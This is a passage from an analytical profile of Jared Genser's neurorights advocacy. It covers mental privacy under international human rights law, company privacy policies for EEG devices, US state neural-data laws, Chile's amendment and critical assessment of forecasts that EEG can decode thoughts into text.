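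They put most of their hope in general comments, in which expert committees explain in detail what a treaty article means. They also suggested a non-binding UN declaration. They now saw a new treaty as something to consider later, if these measures left serious gaps.

### Mental privacy under Article 17

Article 17 of the Covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. In the *Horizons* paper, Yuste and his co-authors complained that the article does not address mental privacy and that the general comment on it does not mention technology. They were wrong about the comment, which the Human Rights Committee adopted in 1988. It says that the law must regulate how public bodies and private individuals gather and hold personal information "on computers, data banks and other devices". The 2022 report quotes this passage.

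Suppose a company sells a headband that takes an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Under the general comment, states are already expected to protect the wearer from companies as well as officials, regulate how the company stores the recording, and keep it from unauthorized people. If a government wanted the recording, it would need a legal basis and would have to show that taking it was necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve its aim. Genser and colleagues think mass surveillance of brain activity would probably fail this test.

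The gap they identify arises because software can now interpret only a small part of an EEG but may later be able to interpret more. Someone might share a recording to find out how well she meditates, and years later a better program might extract words from the same file. A government agency that lawfully disclosed a stored EEG could also reveal far more than it knew it had. They say that nothing in the committee's decisions limits a lawful disclosure to the relevant information.

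They therefore want the committee to update its comment with rules for neural data. States could collect only narrowly relevant data and allow sharing only in specified circumstances. Holders would have to destroy the data once it had served its purpose, unless the person agreed otherwise. A UN privacy expert had already recommended this for genetic data. The rules are sensible, but the comparison with genetic data suggests that the problem is less unusual than the 2021 paper implied. Stored DNA also becomes more revealing as science improves, and regulating it did not require a new human right.

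The report is less careful where it calls mental privacy "absolute" and says that any state interference without consent should count as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Article 17 allows interference that is lawful and not arbitrary. Elsewhere, the report accepts that the law could let officials collect neural data from suspects without their consent in "the narrowest circumstances". These positions contradict each other, and a government that wanted to scan suspects would certainly cite the exception.

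### The dispute over new rights

Jan Christoph Bublitz, a German legal scholar and one of the sharpest critics of neurorights, argued in 2022 that states should not adopt the rights proposed by Yuste's Columbia initiative. He thought they would add to an inflation of rights, that they treated the brain as more exceptional than it is, and that their proponents had neglected existing legal scholarship. He wanted courts and UN bodies to develop existing rights instead. In 2024 he published another article, whose title includes the phrase "restating and reaffirming the multi-layered protection of the person", according to barnoldlaw's *Neurotech* (2025).

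The UN human rights office had raised the same issue in a March 2022 background paper, which Genser and his co-authors quote. The office said that people should ask whether existing law was already sufficient before adding new rights.

Critics also object that the rights are badly defined, and the foundation's own documents support this objection. The 2021 paper defines identity as control over one's "physical and mental integrity", while the 2022 report defines it as a sense of self. A version from August 2021 called for boundaries to "prohibit technology from disrupting the sense of self", which could rule out some medical treatment. The 2022 report describes a man who had treated his depression with an implanted electrode for seven years and found that it disrupted his sense of self. He might still have preferred that to the depression. A workable right would have to depend on whether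 he had given informed consent, which medical law already requires.

Joseph Fins, an American physician and ethicist, raised a related concern in 2022 about Chile, which had amended its constitution the year before to protect brain activity. He argued that rights should go beyond preventing interference and also help people with brain injuries regain abilities. Fair access to augmentation partly addresses this, but it fits the Covenant least well of the neurorights, because the treaty mostly limits what governments may do to people and places few requirements on what they must provide.

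The foundation has moved towards its critics on whether new human rights are needed. Around the time of his prize, Yuste wanted to add five new rights to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Columbia News' *Columbia Neuroscientist Rafael Yuste Awarded Eliasson Global Leadership Prize*. The foundation's website now says that it does not advocate new human rights and that its work includes interpreting and clarifying human rights law and amending existing laws. Genser told EFF that existing treaties already cover some of the five concerns and that others might need further interpretation. He has also narrowed the task, saying in *Decoding Brain Data*, an episode of the podcast Policy Prompt, that the foundation is focusing first on mental privacy, which is much easier to define than identity.

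This approach has practical advantages. When the *Horizons* paper came out, 173 countries had already joined the Covenant. People in those that have accepted an optional protocol can complain to the Human Rights Committee. A new treaty would take years to negotiate, and the Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnology and Human Rights* doubts that new international obligations would win enough political support.

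But it will protect people less than Genser sometimes suggests. He told EFF that once a country ratifies a treaty, the rights in it become enforceable there. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main provisions would not take effect in American courts without further legislation, and it has not accepted the complaints protocol. China, where Genser says schools and factories have tested brain-monitoring headsets, has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The 2022 report describes general comments as binding on every member state, but most lawyers regard them as authoritative guidance that governments can dispute.

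Genser accepts that treaties are not enough. He wants hard law, which for him includes national and state laws that people can enforce against companies as well as treaties that bind governments.

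## Work as general counsel: the United Nations, company policies and state laws

### The United Nations

Genser's first official result on neurotechnology was resolution 51/3, which the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote on 6 October 2022. It asked the council's Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to examine how neurotechnology affects human rights, recommend how the council could address any gaps, and report in September 2024. It also invited the committees that monitor human rights treaties to consider the subject. The resolution fell well short of the hard law Genser wanted, because it created no new right and placed no duty on any state or company.

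Perseus Strategies lists "leading a draft resolution" among the foundation's successes. The governments of Greece, Chile and Singapore formally submitted the draft, according to Neurotech Reports, an industry newsletter, though the foundation may well have influenced them. Five months earlier, Genser and his co-authors had urged the UN to develop a common approach and to interpret its existing treaties further, and the council took a step in that direction. But the UN secretary-general had already called in 2021 for clarifying how human rights apply to neurotechnology, and the council cited him. It is harder to tell how much Genser himself contributed, because the foundation describes its lobbying as a joint effort.

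The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* names privacy, personal integrity, health, fair trial, freedom of thought and freedom from torture among the rights most at risk. UN treaties already cover all of these, which fits the foundation's present view that the treaties need interpretation more than additions. In a brief from the United Nations (2025), scientific advisers wrote that the steps taken so far were necessary but might not be enough. They suggested reviewing data protection laws around the world to see which ones work.

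In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) explains that medical uses are already strictly regulated and that the concern is about products such as headbands and ear pods. Genser told EFF in 2025 that he had just spoken on a panel hosted by the UN's drugs and crime office and Interpol, which were starting a joint project to examine how police might use neurotechnology and to write guidelines for it.

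### Thirty companies and their privacy policies

Genser had far more control over the foundation's study of companies that sell brain-sensing devices. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) compared what 30 companies promised their customers with international standards for handling personal data. Stephen Damianos was then director of technology and human rights at Genser's firm, Perseus Strategies, so two of the three authors worked there. Damianos is now the foundation's executive director.

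The researchers searched the internet for devices that anyone could buy or pre-order and that collected neural data. They left out medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it, although they included a depression headset that they describe only as a stimulator. Most of the 30 companies sold EEG headbands or headsets for sleep, meditation or concentration. From August 2023 the team wrote to each company up to three times, and 11 replied. Two researchers independently classified each policy, and a third helped settle disagreements.

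Genser and his co-authors used six standards. Three are binding law: the European Union's data protection regulation, an African Union convention and the California Consumer Privacy Act. The other three are guidelines from the OECD, the Organization of American States and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. They acknowledge that a company could fall short of these standards without breaking any law that applied to it.

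| What companies stated in their policies | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| They mention neural data | 13 |
| They try to collect as little data as possible | 4 |
| They may share personal information with third parties | 20 |
| They may hand data over in response to legal requests | 17 |
| Users can withdraw consent, at least in some places | 16 |
| Users can delete data, at least in some places | 14 |
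| They encrypt data | 6 |
| They will tell users about a security breach | 5 |

Eight companies had policies that covered only their websites and did not deal with the device at all.

Genser's spoken summary is harsher than these results. He told EFF that 29 of the 30 companies had "carte blanche" to download, transfer and sell people's data. He and his co-authors had written that 29 companies "appear to have access" to neural data without meaningful limits. They inferred this partly from silence, presuming that a company had access unless they learned otherwise. The one exception was the Unicorn headset, and they learned only by emailing its maker, g.tec, that the recordings go straight to the customer's own computer. Nineteen companies never replied, and some of them might have given the same answer.

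The study also contains a counterexample, FocusCalm, which tells customers that their EEG data stays in an app on their phone and that the app erases it after each use. Genser and colleagues accept this claim but still count the company among the 29.

His claim about selling is weaker still. Two companies imply that they sell data, four say that they do not, and 24 do not mention it. The figure of 29 for sharing combines the 20 companies that reserve the right to share with nine whose policies are unclear. That is a reasonable warning to a buyer, but a company does not gain permission to share or sell data by leaving the subject out of its policy. In Europe, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data whether or not its policy mentions one. It would be fairer to say that most of the companies did not tell customers what happened to their neural data and that very few had promised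 to keep it to themselves.

Companies disagreed about whether neural data counted as personal data. EMOTIV, which sells EEG headsets, told customers that EEG data on its own cannot identify anyone and so is not personal information. Healium, which sells a meditation system, told them the opposite. Genser and his co-authors believe that all neural data will eventually be traceable to a person, though they knew of no case in which a current EEG system had been used to identify someone. The disagreement matters because companies often keep "de-identified" recordings indefinitely, even after a customer closes an account.

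The foundation presented the study at a press conference on 17 April 2024, the day Colorado's governor signed the first American law on neural data. The foundation now plans to score the industry every year. It says Damianos led a four-hour workshop in California in spring 2026 to test and refine the scorecard.

### Colorado

The US federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects EEG recordings made in a hospital, but it generally does not cover those from a meditation headband with similar sensors, because the seller is not a health care provider and markets the device for wellness. State privacy laws gave extra protection to genetic and biometric data, but Genser told Coda Story that neural data was neither, since it is electrical.

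Genser exaggerated when he told EFF that consumer devices faced "no regulation of any kind". California law, for example, already treated any information that a company could reasonably link to a consumer as personal, so an EEG recording stored under a customer's name probably qualified. But the law did not clearly place such recordings in the "sensitive" category, which has stronger protection.

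The Colorado bill began with Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist. In spring 2023 he took the idea to Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state representative, and arranged for her to meet Yuste and Genser, as reported in Law Week Colorado's *First in the Nation Bill Would Protect Coloradans’ Biological and Neural Data*. Kipp and a Republican, Matt Soper, took House Bill 24-1058 through the House. Pauzauskie later became the foundation's medical director and wrote the medical journal article *Protecting Neural Data Privacy* (2024) with Genser and Yuste.

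Genser testified for the foundation on 30 January 2024, and the House committee approved the bill 11–0, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB24-1058* (2024). Yuste also testified. At the Senate hearing in March, Damianos spoke for the foundation, and the record does not list Genser. The Neurorights Foundation's newsletter, *Neuroage* (2024), claimed "unanimous support", and Yuste later recalled a single vote against, but LegiScan's *CO HB1058* (2024) records final votes of 34–0 in the Senate and 59–3 in the House.

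The best evidence of the foundation's influence is the wording of the law. In the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), legislators declare that such recordings hold "distinctive information about the structure and functioning of individual brains". Genser and his co-authors use the same words in the company study, published the same month. It is unclear who wrote them first, but the two groups evidently shared text.

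Technology companies wanted a narrower law. CCIA (2024), a trade association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and the State Privacy & Security Coalition (2024) called the definition of neural data too broad. TechNet, another industry group, asked legislators to cover biological data only when a company actually uses it to identify someone. The House committee amended the definitions.

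The law Colorado passed may have a loophole. It treats neural data as a type of biological data, which it defines as data that a company uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". A headband company could argue that the law does not cover it because it uses EEG only to calculate a meditation score, never to identify anyone. A customer could reply that the next sentence of the definition includes neural data without repeating the condition. If a court agreed with the company, the law would not cover much of what worried Genser.

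### California and Montana

California avoided this problem. Democratic state senator Josh Becker wrote Senate Bill 1223, and the foundation was its official sponsor, meaning the outside group that promotes a bill. CalMatters lists Genser as a witness on 16 April and 2 July 2024. Doctors' groups supported the bill, and staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) recommended that the agency support it too. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA opposed it. Yuste told EFF that he and Genser had not met a single opponent of protecting brain data. That may be true of the principle, but the bills did have opponents. The Assembly passed the final version 76–0, according to the Neurorights Foundation (2024), and it became law on 28 September.

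In California, neural data means information that comes from measuring a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system and "is not inferred from nonneural information". The definition has no condition about identification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024) explains that inferred information is excluded because all human behaviour starts in the nervous system, so almost any measurement of a person could otherwise count. A headband's EEG recording is therefore neural data, but a company's guess about someone's stress based on their breathing is not.

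Suppose a woman uses a headband to see how calm she is. In Colorado, if the law covers her recordings, the company needs her consent before it processes them. In California, the company can begin without asking, but she can tell it to use the recordings only to provide the service she would reasonably expect, such as her meditation scores. That should stop it from using them to choose advertisements. But she has to know about this right and use it, and the law exempts many small companies. Genser has also mentioned the rights to see data, delete it and prevent its sale, but Californians already had those rights for personal information in general.

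Montana followed in 2025 by adding neural data to its genetic privacy law. Perseus Strategies says only that the foundation supported efforts there, which is much more modest than its claim to have secured the Colorado law.

### From the states to Congress

Genser is working through the states because Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general consumer privacy law. The latest attempt he describes was the American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan bill in the Congress that ended in January 2025. He told EFF that the foundation got neural data added to the draft, but the bill died before a committee vote. He thinks the bill tried to cover too much, since it dealt with about a dozen kinds of data, each with an industry association to defend it.

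Genser hopes that as states pass slightly different laws, companies will tire of following them all and ask Congress for a common standard. He told Bloomberg Law in *Brain-Scanning Privacy Protections Get California Consideration* that California matters most because so many large technology companies are based there. He wants the national law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Companies may ask for a national law to replace the state ones. CCIA was already calling for a comprehensive federal law when it opposed Colorado's bill. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could undo the protections the foundation had helped to win.

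In September 2025 three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, introduced the MIND Act after taking advice from the Neurorights Foundation. The foundation calls it the first bill in Congress on governing neurotechnology. It would require the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules, but it would not directly restrict companies. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. In California, a second bill on neural data, SB 44, stalled in committee in May 2025 and died the following February.

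The foundation was more successful in Canada, where it worked with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. In February 2026 the federal privacy commissioner added neural data collected by businesses to official guidance on sensitive information. The foundation says this made Canada the first country to protect such data nationally. This claim is hard to reconcile with the foundation's own claims about Chile, and the guidance interprets an existing law without changing it.

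### Who deserves credit for Chile?

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Perseus Strategies lists the amendment among the foundation's successes, but Chilean senators introduced it in October 2020, the month before Genser's Tällberg prize became public, and the foundation probably did not exist until 2021. Genser told EFF that Yuste "led the charge" in Chile. Yuste's earlier group at Columbia later became part of the foundation, so it can claim his work as its own history. There is little sign that Genser did much of that work, and the Chilean politicians who wrote and passed the amendment deserve more credit than either of them.

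In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's neurorights amendment, ordering EMOTIV to delete the brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator.

### Turning thoughts into text

Much of the urgency of Genser's campaign comes from his forecast that wearable devices will soon turn thoughts into text. He told Coda Story that within the next few years they would do so at 75 to 80 words a minute with 90 per cent accuracy. Speaking to EFF in 2025, he estimated that EEG could produce 10 or 15 words a minute with perhaps 40 to 50 per cent accuracy, and suggested that the technology might be perfected in three or four years, in 2028 or 2029. Companies could then extract words from customers' old meditation recordings. In the company study, he and his co-authors also expected such devices within a few years but called the pace "extremely difficult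 to predict".

One of his main examples is an EEG helmet from Sydney. In a lecture described in the Stanford Center for Human Rights and International Justice's *Jared Genser discusses the human rights implications of neurotechnologies* (2024), he said it could decode silent thoughts with 40 to 60 per cent accuracy. But the volunteers were silently reading passages that the researchers had chosen. The reported score of about 40 per cent measured the share of the software's words that also appeared in the passage, and a program that is good at predicting English will get some of those right without brain data.

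In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Hyejeong Jo and colleagues found that researchers had often given the software the correct earlier words while it was predicting the next one. They also found that such programs could do about as well with random noise as with EEG recordings. The early accuracy figures are therefore a poor basis for a forecast, though EEG may still contain usable information about words.

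Larger machines have produced better results. In 2025 researchers at Meta recorded volunteers' brains while they typed sentences, and used AI to work out the letters. With magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and needs a large scanner in a shielded room, the software got about 32 per cent of the characters wrong, compared with 67 per cent with EEG. The volunteers' finger movements also gave the software signals it would not get from someone sitting still and thinking.

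The best evidence for Genser's forecast comes from implants. He cites work in California in which electrodes on a paralysed woman's brain let a computer produce about 80 words a minute as she tried to speak. This shows that brain activity contains the information needed to decode attempted speech, but a headband records a much fainter and more blurred signal through the skull. More data and better AI could partly compensate for the weaker signal, and Genser's deadline has not yet passed.

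Decoding words from old brain recordings of people meditating would be harder than live dictation. To train a decoder at the University of Texas, each volunteer listened to 16 hours of stories in a brain scanner so that the software could learn how that person's brain responded to known words. Someone who bought a headband to meditate has given the company no such text to match with her recordings, and she may not have been thinking in sentences. Genser told EFF that one company, Muse, had a hundred million hours of these recordings. The company study gives a similar figure for EMOTIV, but in minutes.

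Genser and colleagues quote the ethicists Anna Wexler and Peter Reiner, who found "little evidence" that consumer EEG products change people's mental states and behaviour as advertised. The study did not test the devices. If the devices work badly, their recordings may also reveal less than Genser fears. His case for protecting the data is stronger when it concerns illness. Doctors already use EEG to detect epilepsy, and a company with good enough recordings might learn that a customer has it before she does.
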